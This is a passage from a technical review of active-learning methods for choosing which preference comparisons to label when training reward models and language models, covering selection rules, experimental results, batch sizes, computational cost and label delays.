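Both steps select the top k by score, and neither checks how similar the picks are. The first may even reduce variety, because it could pick mostly prompts that call for long answers. It measures unpredictability by the average of −log(probability of the response), which is a sum over tokens, so longer responses tend to score higher. A response of 200 tokens, each with a probability of 50%, scores 139, while one of 50 tokens at 25% each scores 69. This step would select the prompt with the longer response even though the model gave each of its tokens a higher probability.

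The preference for large gaps also costs information, because the model can already predict most of those labels.

Oh and colleagues tested the rule on four models with 1.7 to 7 billion parameters. They used 10,000 examples from each of three datasets, which covered harmlessness, helpfulness and general instructions. They trained each model three times. Reward models or GPT-5 models supplied the labels and then judged the results.

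Random selection had a higher average win rate than the active rule in 17 of the 27 combinations of model, dataset and judge, including all six with a GPT-5 judge. For example, with GPT-5 judging Qwen2.5-7B on general instructions, the win rate was 54.7% with random selection and 49.0% with the active rule. Many of the other differences were small compared with the variation between runs.

The paper suggests that active selection may still make training more stable, as it did when Gemma 2B was trained to be harmless. The results on general instructions weaken this claim. With a weak reward model as judge, Llama-3.2-3B lost an average of 9.4 points on standard benchmarks under active selection and gained 1.1 under random selection. With a stronger reward model as judge, Qwen3-1.7B and Gemma 2B each lost more than 9 points under both methods. One collapsed run out of three can produce averages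 like these, so the apparent benefit for Gemma 2B could be luck.

Oh and colleagues think random selection does well because the model's own responses are already informative and because pretraining leaves little for a selection rule to add. The active rule also took 181 seconds per cycle of querying and updating, compared with 9 seconds for random selection. Diversity-based rules might do better, but the experiment didn't include one.

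### Choosing responses when every prompt gets one pair

*ActiveUltraFeedback* reports much larger gains from active selection. The researchers had 30 language models, ranging from 0.5 to 671 billion parameters, respond to about 60,000 prompts. In each round, they chose one pair of responses for each of 64 prompts, and a language model judged which response was better. The random baseline also used one pair for each of the same prompts, so the selection rules differed only in which responses they chose.

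The researchers used each set of pairs to train two models, a language model with DPO and a separate reward model. The table gives the improvement over the starting model, measured on four general benchmarks for the language model and on RewardBench 2 for the reward model:

| Rule | How it chooses two responses | Language model | Reward model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | At random | +0.046 | +0.278 |
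| InfoMax | The pair with the most uncertain win probability | +0.016 | +0.297 |
| DRTS | The best and worst responses, each under randomly drawn plausible rewards | +0.127 | +0.312 |
| DeltaUCB | The pair with the highest win probability under optimistic assumptions | +0.120 | +0.339 |
| DeltaQwen | Always the same small model and the same large model | +0.137 | +0.100 |

DRTS and DeltaUCB, the paper's two new rules, both aim to choose pairs with a large gap in quality. With 5,000 to 10,000 pairs chosen by either rule, DPO produced better language models than with 60,000 random pairs. This result is the basis for the paper's claim that active selection can match the baselines with as little as one-sixth of the data.

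The saving was much smaller for reward models, which needed 40,000 selected pairs to match training on the complete dataset without active selection. Even that saving is uncertain, because when the researchers repeated the selection with five random seeds, the average reward-model gains were 0.277 for DRTS and 0.282 for DeltaUCB, close to the 0.278 for random selection in the table. The repeated runs may have used different settings, since the researchers tuned the rules separately for language models and reward models. The language-model gains held up better, at 0.114 for DRTS and 0.101 for DeltaUCB.

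InfoMax, which chooses the most uncertain pairs, did worse than random selection for DPO but better for reward models. The reward-model gain was 0.019, just under the 0.02 that the paper treats as significant, and slightly more than that on two other sets of prompts. InfoMax mostly chose responses from small, older models, whose quality was hard to predict.

DeltaQwen comes closest to a test of diversity. It takes every pair from the same two models, and it gave the best DPO result in the table but by far the worst reward model. The researchers attribute this to a lack of diversity. Because random selection scored well on reward modeling, they infer that variety matters more for reward models than large gaps do. But DeltaQwen also labels the larger model's response as better without using a judge, so a reward model could learn to recognize the larger model's style. Having the judge label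 DeltaQwen's pairs would separate the two explanations. The paper leaves explicit diversity constraints and the choice of prompts to future work.

Looking for large gaps worked well here but not for Oh and colleagues. A likely reason is that the candidates differed more, which can let a selection rule gain more. Oh and colleagues compared responses from a single model, while *ActiveUltraFeedback* could pair a very strong model with a very weak one. On the judge's five-point scale, the winning and losing responses averaged 4.75 and 1.97 with DRTS, compared with 4.52 and 3.56 with random selection. When the researchers limited the candidates to the 15 largest models, DRTS did substantially worse. It did nearly as well with only the five largest and five smallest models as with all 30.

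### Labels for questions with right answers

*COACT* (Xu, Parmar and colleagues, 2026) tested active selection on math and physics questions. Its method, CoAct, has a language model answer each question eight times. It treats a response with the most common final answer as preferred and one with the least common answer as rejected. CoAct then sends a more reliable labeler the questions where the answers agree least, and those where the answers agree but the question is far from any that the labeler has already confirmed. The model trains on its own labels for many of the remaining questions, and it also writes new questions to train on.

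The labeler in the main experiments was GPT-5 with access to the correct answers. It labeled 300 pairs in each of four rounds. These are the final accuracies for Llama3-8B on the three datasets:

| Method | GSM8K | MATH | WebInstruct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random selection | 34.6% | 12.1% | 9.6% |
| Muldrew-style rule (entropy and preference certainty) | 39.4% | 13.1% | 14.9% |
| CoAct, using only GPT-5's labels | 36.4% | 12.0% | 13.5% |
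| Full CoAct | 43.6% | 14.5% | 16.0% |

Full CoAct did best, but it also trained on more data than the other methods. When trained on only the 1,200 labels from GPT-5, it beat random selection on two datasets, did slightly worse than random on MATH, and trailed the Muldrew-style rule on all three. Most of its lead therefore came from the extra training data, not from choosing better questions to label.

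CoAct doesn't enforce diversity within a batch. It measures how far a question is from questions confirmed in earlier rounds, but not from others in the same batch. Several near-copies of one unusual question would have similar distances, so the method could select them all. Xu and colleagues didn't test a diversity rule separately either.

The result for the Muldrew-style rule is more interesting, because it beat random selection in five of the six combinations of model and dataset, and by an average of 3.3 points over all six. Some of this could be chance, since the main results have no error bars. But the labeler knew the correct answers to the questions, so uncertain comparisons weren't noisy ones. The two papers may also have tested different rules, since Oh and colleagues chose pairs with the largest predicted reward gaps, while Xu and colleagues say their version of the certainty criterion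 favors pairs with low confidence.

### When coverage makes a batch worse

Choosing distant questions worked well for CoAct. Among questions where the model's answers agreed, the most distant ones had a wrong self-assigned label 83 to 87% of the time, compared with 70 to 74% for those with the least agreement. A labeler could correct these mistakes. In a pool of ordinary user prompts, however, the most distant item may be a fragment of code pasted by accident, and labeling it would teach the model little.

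A small share of bad prompts can fill a whole batch. Suppose a pool has 20,000 prompts and 2% of them, or 400, are garbled. A random batch of 320 would include about six. Greedy k-center repeatedly picks the prompt farthest from those already chosen, so if the garbled prompts are far from the normal ones and from each other, it could choose garbled prompts for the entire batch. If they are close together, one or two picks would cover them and the damage would be small. Developers can check which case they have by reading the first few dozen picks. They can also limit the damage by choosing half of each batch at random.

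Noisy comparisons are harder to spot because their prompts can look normal. The earlier example about length and friendliness showed that repeating a question can be more useful than asking a new one whose labels are very noisy. A rule that uses only embeddings can't identify these cases, because embeddings don't indicate how much annotators will disagree.

Coverage can also hurt when the pool is clean and developers have already removed the duplicates. A subject that still fills much of the pool is probably there because users often ask about it, and spreading labels evenly would give it too few. For example, suppose one subject makes up 55% of a pool and nine others make up 5% each. Labels on one subject teach the model nothing about the others, and the error on a subject halves each time its labels quadruple. The last column weights each subject's error by its share of the pool:

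| How the labels are divided | Common subject | Each rare subject | Average error (best = 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| At random | 55% | 5% | 1.06 |
| Evenly | 10% | 10% | 1.21 |
| To minimize average error | 35% | 7% | 1.00 |

Random selection comes within 6% of the best possible result, while dividing labels evenly among subjects is 21% worse than the best. The best division gives rare subjects more labels than random selection does, but it still gives the common subject five times as many as any other. A coverage term with a small weight could therefore beat random selection in this pool, while one with a large weight would do worse.

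The answer changes if developers care about rare subjects out of proportion to their share of the pool. Covering subjects evenly lowers the error on each rare subject by 29% compared with random selection, but more than doubles the error on the common one. Developers might accept that larger error if the rare subjects were requests for dangerous information, where a single bad response could do serious harm.

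## How do annotation vendors' batch sizes limit the choice of method?

Melo and colleagues chose 320 comparisons per round, and Shen and colleagues chose at most 1,000. Commercial projects can label far more at a time. *Llama 2* (2023) reports that Meta collected 1,418,091 comparisons in 14 weekly batches. The average was about 101,000 per week, and later batches were generally larger.

The cost of training annotators is one reason to order so many labels at once. Citovsky, DeSalvo and colleagues (2021) write in *Batch Active Learning at Scale* that annotators need considerable training for subtle tasks, and that only a long queue of work justifies the expense.

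Meta's figures don't show how large a typical order is. *Llama 2* also lists 43,966 comparisons in Anthropic's Harmless dataset and 13,333 in OpenAI's WebGPT dataset. These are whole datasets rather than single orders, yet either would fit into half of an average Meta batch. The smallest order a vendor accepts sets a lower limit on k, and the turnaround time determines how much the model will have changed by the time the labels arrive. Developers need to know both before they choose a method.

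Meta's procedure also left little to select from. Annotators wrote a prompt and then chose between two responses from two versions of the model, with varied sampling settings. They labeled each comparison as soon as they created it, so there was no pool of unlabeled comparisons. Meta used this format mainly because it produced diverse prompts.

A selection method could still fit into such a procedure. A developer could generate ten responses to each new prompt and use the method to choose which of the 45 possible pairs to show. The selection would have to be almost instant, and Shen and colleagues say that D-optimal design is fast enough to run while a user waits. Alternatively, annotators could write all the prompts first and label comparisons later, which would create a pool to select from but split the work into two jobs.

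### Do smaller batches teach the model more?

Shen and colleagues compared batches of 125, 250, 500 and 1,000 comparisons. With smaller batches, both D-optimal rules gave better results from the same number of labels, and those results were generally more stable. The other rules showed no clear trend. Because their small network retrains in minutes, the researchers recommend small batches and frequent retraining.

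The test also drew more candidates per label when batches were small. Each round drew 20,000 new candidates, whatever the batch size, and collecting 10,000 labels takes 80 rounds with batches of 125 but only ten with batches of 1,000. A selection rule therefore keeps one candidate in 160 with the small batches and one in 20 with the large ones. Some of the improvement may come from this wider choice rather than from more up-to-date predictions. Keeping the total number of candidates constant would separate the two effects.

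Biyik and colleagues tested their DPP method with different batch sizes on their simulated driving task, averaging the results over 100 random reward functions. Larger batches took less computing time per query, but the method needed more queries to learn the reward equally well. The researchers suggest starting with small batches and increasing the size, because the first queries are the most informative.

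Doubling the batch size each time is a simple way to do this. Ten batches that start at 125 and keep doubling contain 127,875 comparisons, about as many as ten equal batches of 12,800. With doubling, the model has already learned from 875 labels when it helps choose the fourth batch, whereas with equal batches it has to choose 12,800 comparisons before it learns from any. But the last doubled batch contains half of all the labels, so any redundancy in it is expensive.

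### How the computation grows with the order

As batch size grows, computation increases much faster for some selection methods than for others. The table gives the approximate number of arithmetic operations needed to choose one batch from a pool of N = 100,000 comparisons with d = 64 features, excluding the prior computation of features and acquisition scores. The BatchBALD row assumes ten plausible models and 10,000 sampled outcomes.

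| Method | Operations grow with | k = 320 | k = 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top-k selection | N | 100,000 | 100,000 |
| BAL-PM | N × k | 32 million | 1 billion |
| Greedy k-center | N × k × d | 2 billion | 64 billion |
| Greedy D-optimal design | N × k × d | 2 billion | 64 billion |
| Greedy DPP | N × k² | 10 billion | 10 trillion |
| BatchBALD | N × k × outcomes × models × 2 | 6 trillion | 200 trillion |

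The DPP figures grow fastest because each candidate's score depends on its similarity to every query already in the batch. When the batch has j queries, updating one candidate takes about 2j operations, which adds up to about k² operations per candidate over a batch of k. D-optimal design avoids this growth by summarizing all the earlier picks in one d × d matrix, so the 10,000th pick takes no longer than the first. Its figure assumes that the computer stores each candidate's score and corrects it after every pick. Recalculating the scores from scratch, as in the earlier estimate for 500 picks, would take about 64 times as long.

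K-center stores each candidate's distance to its nearest center, so after each pick it only has to measure the distance to the new center. BAL-PM does even less work per pick because it calculates the distances between prompts before the first round.

Memory can also limit the choice. The full DPP kernel for 100,000 comparisons has 10 billion entries, which take up 40 gigabytes at four bytes each. Greedy selection can instead calculate just one row of similarities for each pick, which comes to 1 billion entries, or 4 gigabytes, for a batch of 10,000.

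A processor core that performs a billion operations per second would take ten seconds to choose 320 comparisons with a greedy DPP and almost three hours to choose 10,000. A graphics processor is far faster, so a DPP batch of 10,000 is still practical. Using a DPP to choose 100,000 comparisons from a pool of a million would take about 400 gigabytes of memory and a thousand times as many operations as the batch of 10,000. D-optimal design would need about 6 trillion operations to choose 100,000 from the same pool, fewer than the DPP needs for 10,000.

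Melo and colleagues argue that even greedy approximations to joint information are impractical for language-model preferences. More computing power wouldn't be enough to make BatchBALD practical, because the number of plausible models limits its score. A batch that provided 50 bits would require at least 2^50 models, or about a quadrillion.

Large BatchBALD, the approximation by Rubashevskii and colleagues, combines single BALD scores with the information shared by pairs of labels. This makes it several times faster than BatchBALD. But pairwise formulas can subtract too much when many comparisons overlap. Suppose a formula adds up the BALD scores and subtracts the overlap of every pair. Two copies of query 1 from the earlier example overlap by 0.320 bits. A third copy would change the total by 0.531 − 2 × 0.320 = −0.109 bits, although its label adds 0.120. Larger batches contain more such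 pairs, so the error could grow with the size of the order.

### When an order is a large part of the pool

A random batch is hard to beat on variety when it is small, but that changes as the order grows. The next table uses the TL;DR pool, with its 92,858 comparisons and about 14,000 prompts, and assumes that every prompt has equally many comparisons:

| Batch size | Distinct prompts in a random batch | Most possible | Extra prompts from perfect spreading |
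|---|---|---|---|
| 320 | 317 | 320 | 1% |
| 10,000 | 7,400 | 10,000 | 35% |
| 14,000 | 9,300 | 14,000 | 51% |
| 30,000 | 12,900 | 14,000 | 8% |
| 92,858 | 14,000 | 14,000 | 0% |

In a random batch of 10,000, more than a quarter of the comparisons repeat a prompt. Spreading picks over prompts can therefore help much more than in the experiments with 320 comparisons per round. The gain is largest when the order is about as large as the number of prompts. In larger orders, every method has to repeat prompts, so the difference shrinks. The table counts only prompts, but a second comparison on the same prompt can still be informative.

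*Minimum-Margin Active Learning* (2019) reports that top-k selection, which chooses examples by uncertainty alone, gives less diverse batches as either the batch or the pool grows.

The choice of method hardly matters when the order is nearly as large as the pool, because any two batches of k comparisons from a pool of N must share at least 2k − N. If a developer ordered 80,000 labels from the TL;DR pool, any two methods would select at least 67,142 of the same comparisons, or 84% of the order.

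Developers can make the choice of method matter again by enlarging the pool. Generating more responses to the same prompts is the quickest way, but comparisons that share responses overlap, so new prompts add more variety.

### Shortlists and partitions

The shortlist that Biyik and colleagues use also reduces the computation. Their shortlist is 20 times the batch size, so a batch of 320 needs a shortlist of 6,400. A greedy DPP would then take about 660 million operations instead of 10 billion.

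The same ratio fails for large orders because a batch of 10,000 would require a shortlist of 200,000, twice the size of the pool. A shortlist of 20,000 would fit, but it would reduce the DPP's work only from 10 trillion operations to 2 trillion. The DPP would also have to select half of the shortlist, which would limit its ability to avoid near-copies.

Splitting the pool into m parts of N/m candidates and choosing k/m comparisons from each saves much more computation, reducing a greedy DPP's total work by a factor of m². With 20 parts, choosing 10,000 comparisons from 100,000 takes 25 billion operations instead of 10 trillion. Computers can also process the parts in parallel.

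Citovsky and colleagues ran BADGE and k-center on about 9 million images by randomly splitting them into enough parts to finish each round in less than ten hours. For batches of a million images, k-center needed 20 parts and BADGE needed 200.

A random partition can leave duplicates in the final batch because it separates near-copies, and a method can't detect a duplicate in another part. With 20 parts, two near-copies have only a 5% chance of landing in the same one. If the pool had 100 near-copies of a comparison likely to be selected, each part would contain about five. Even if the method chose only one from each part, the final batch would contain 20 near-copies.

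Grouping similar comparisons before splitting the pool reduces this problem. At a minimum, all comparisons on a prompt should go into the same part. Clustering the difference vectors could also keep the two earlier refusal comparisons together, even though their prompts differ. Making the number of picks from each part proportional to cluster size would keep the batch close to the pool's mix.

### Cluster-Margin

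Citovsky and colleagues designed a method called Cluster-Margin for batches of 100,000 to 1 million labels. It groups the pool once, before the first active round, and then combines those groups with a new uncertainty ranking in each round:

1. Label a random starting set, train the model on it, and use the model's last-layer features to represent every item in the pool.
2. Start with every item in its own cluster, and repeatedly merge the two clusters with the smallest average distance between their members. Stop when the smallest distance exceeds a fixed threshold.
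3. In each round, shortlist the items with the smallest margins. The margin is the difference between the model's two highest class probabilities, so a small margin means that the model is uncertain.
4. Sort the clusters by how many shortlisted items they contain, starting with the smallest.
5. Take one random item from each cluster in that order. Then go around again, skipping clusters that have run out, until the batch is full.

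Suppose a shortlist has 12 comparisons in three clusters of sizes one, two and nine, and the batch size is six. The first pass takes one comparison from each cluster, the second takes one from each of the two larger clusters, and the third takes one from the largest. The batch then has one, two and three comparisons from the clusters, whereas a random half of the shortlist would have 0.5, 1 and 4.5 on average.

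After the initial clustering, the work in each round grows with N log N, where N is the number of comparisons in the pool. It doesn't depend on the batch size, so selecting an order of 10,000 takes hardly longer than selecting one of 320. The initial clustering grows with N² log N, or about 170 billion operations for 100,000 comparisons. Citovsky and colleagues reduced this by clustering only a starting set and assigning every other item to one of those clusters, with no loss of performance in their experiments. With a starting set of 5,000, the same pool would take less than a billion operations.

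The main test used Open Images, a dataset with about 20,000 possible labels for the objects in its images. The model learned from yes-or-no labels, such as whether a given image contains a dog. Each run had ten rounds, and the researchers ran every method three times. The shortlist was ten times the batch size. This table shows how many labels Cluster-Margin needed to match the best result of each other method, as a percentage of the labels that method used:

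| Other method | Batches of 100,000 | Batches of 1 million |
|---|---|---|
| Ranking by margin alone | 71% | 37% |
| BADGE | 66% | 38% |
| K-center | 53% | 40% |
| Random selection | 52% | 35% |

The comparison with ranking by margin is the most informative because the two methods use the same uncertainty score and differ only in the clustering. Clustering saved 29% of the labels with batches of 100,000 and 63% with batches of a million, as expected if redundancy is a bigger problem in larger batches. BADGE's results are harder to judge because the researchers ran it on separate parts of the pool. At the smaller batch size, though, k-center ran on the whole pool and still did worse than ranking by margin.

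This pool had more than 57 million labels to choose from, so even the batches of a million were small by comparison. An order of 100,000 comparisons from a pool of 150,000 would leave much less room for improvement, even though the order is a tenth of the size of those batches.

The researchers also tested batches of 5,000 on three smaller image datasets. Cluster-Margin was the most accurate on two of them and about equal to ranking by margin on the third. K-center did no better than random selection on any of them.

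Later results are less favorable to clustering. *Is margin all you need?* (2022) included Cluster-Margin in a large comparison on tabular data, where each example is a row of measurements. Ranking by margin matched or beat the more elaborate methods in a wide range of settings. Clustering may therefore help only when the pool has enough near-duplicates and the batch is large enough to include several of them.

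Assuming that a model could fit all the labels without error, Citovsky and colleagues prove that, for one simple kind of model, a related method needs roughly d / log k times as many labels as picking uncertain items at random. This saves labels only if d is smaller than log k, which is about 9 for a batch of 10,000 and 14 for a batch of a million. With 64 features, the result doesn't guarantee a saving. It could still be relevant if the features vary mainly along a few directions, as the researchers expect.

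### Adapting Cluster-Margin to preferences

Cluster-Margin would need a different uncertainty score for preference data. With two possible answers, the comparisons with the smallest margins are those with predicted preferences closest to 50%, and many of these are near-ties with noisy labels. Ranking by BALD instead would remove some of this noise and keep the efficient second stage. The clustering would also need one of the corrections for swapped responses.

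*Minimum-Margin Active Learning* offers another possible score. Several models are trained on resampled data, and each item's score is the smallest margin that any of them predicts. The computation grows only with N, but like ranking by margin, this score would favor near-ties.

Developers could also skip the clustering and take turns among prompts, so that no prompt gets a second comparison until every prompt on the shortlist has one. This works like a cap that rises when necessary, so the batch always fills. Like the cap, the method would miss near-copies with different prompts, but it would be easy to run on an order of any size.

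Starting with the smallest clusters is risky because garbled prompts often form clusters of their own. If the order has fewer comparisons than there are clusters, these prompts could fill much of it before the method reaches the common subjects. A developer could shuffle the clusters or require a minimum cluster size.

### Splitting an order into releases

A developer can split a large order into smaller batches if the vendor lets them decide when comparisons enter the queue. For example, an order of 10,000 can go out as ten releases of 1,000, with retraining in between.

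Suppose 50 annotators take five minutes per comparison, as Gleave and Irving estimate. They label 600 comparisons an hour, so each release of 1,000 takes 100 minutes. If retraining takes five minutes, as it might for Shen and colleagues' small network, annotators who wait for it are idle about 5% of the time. Melo and colleagues ran 75 rounds of BAL-PM in about a day on one GPU, or about 19 minutes per round, which would leave the same team idle about 16% of the time. A full-sized reward model could take hours to retrain, and then waiting for it would use up more of the annotators' time than it saved.

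Overlapping the releases removes the waiting. While annotators work on the second release, the developer trains the model on the first and chooses the third. The developer then chooses each release with a model that hasn't learned from the previous one.

This delay can bring back the redundancy that splitting was meant to remove. Suppose query 1 from the earlier example is in the second release, and its label hasn't arrived when the developer chooses the third. Ranking by BALD would still put query 2, which also tests length, ahead of query 3, which would add more information.

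The selection rule should therefore treat pending comparisons as if they were already in the batch. D-optimal design can add them to its information matrix, and BAL-PM can raise the counts around their prompts, because neither update needs labels. With Cluster-Margin, the developer could continue taking turns among clusters from where the last release stopped, instead of starting again with the smallest cluster.

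When an order is split among several vendors, each vendor should get a random share of every release. If one vendor labeled the early releases and another the later ones, a difference between their annotators could look like a change in what people prefer. *Llama 2* reports that the choice of annotation platform or vendor can markedly affect the trained model's performance, though it makes this observation when discussing written example responses.

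### When labels arrive after the model has changed

The language model also changes while developers wait for labels, because each round of training with the reward model changes the responses it writes. *Llama 2* warns that a reward model's accuracy can fall quickly if it isn't trained on examples of these new responses. Meta therefore considered it important to collect comparisons with the latest chat model before each new round of tuning. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) describes a similar practice for comparisons that involve images, where Meta updated its pool of models every week. On that schedule, if labels took a month to arrive, Meta would have updated the pool about four times since the responses were written.

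Labels that arrive late are still worth training on. Meta trained its final helpfulness reward model on all the helpfulness comparisons it had collected and on public data about other models' responses. It saw no sign that the public data made the reward model worse.

The reason for choosing a comparison can go out of date before its label arrives. For example, an ensemble may have disagreed about long, repetitive answers when the developer placed the order. If the language model has stopped writing such answers by the time the labels arrive, the labels will improve predictions that no longer matter much. Sending comparisons in small, frequent batches limits this loss because fewer are waiting for labels whenever the model changes.

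New responses also undo some of the preparation that makes large batches practical, because BAL-PM can reuse its stored features only while the pool stays the same. Melo and colleagues needed a few hours on one graphics processor to extract features with a model of 7 billion parameters, and about four days with models ten or twenty times as large. If a developer replaced the responses every week, extraction with one of the larger models would take more than half of each week on one processor.

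BAL-PM's distances between prompts don't change when the language model writes new responses, as long as the same frozen model produces the embeddings. Clusters of prompts can also be reused. Difference vectors, and any clusters based on them, have to be recomputed. A project with weekly model updates therefore has a practical reason to spread batches by prompt, even though difference vectors measure similarity better.

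Developers can check how outdated a reward model has become by testing it on new comparisons before training it on them. Meta set aside 1,000 comparisons from each batch as test data. Its helpfulness reward model correctly predicted 63% of the labels in Meta's own test sets. At that accuracy, a test of 1,000 comparisons has a standard error of about 1.5 percentage points, so a drop of up to four points between two batches could be due to chance.

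The test comparisons should be a random sample, separate from the ones the selection method picks. A method that picks uncertain comparisons would fill the test set with hard cases, and the reward model would seem to be getting worse even if its accuracy on ordinary comparisons hadn't changed.
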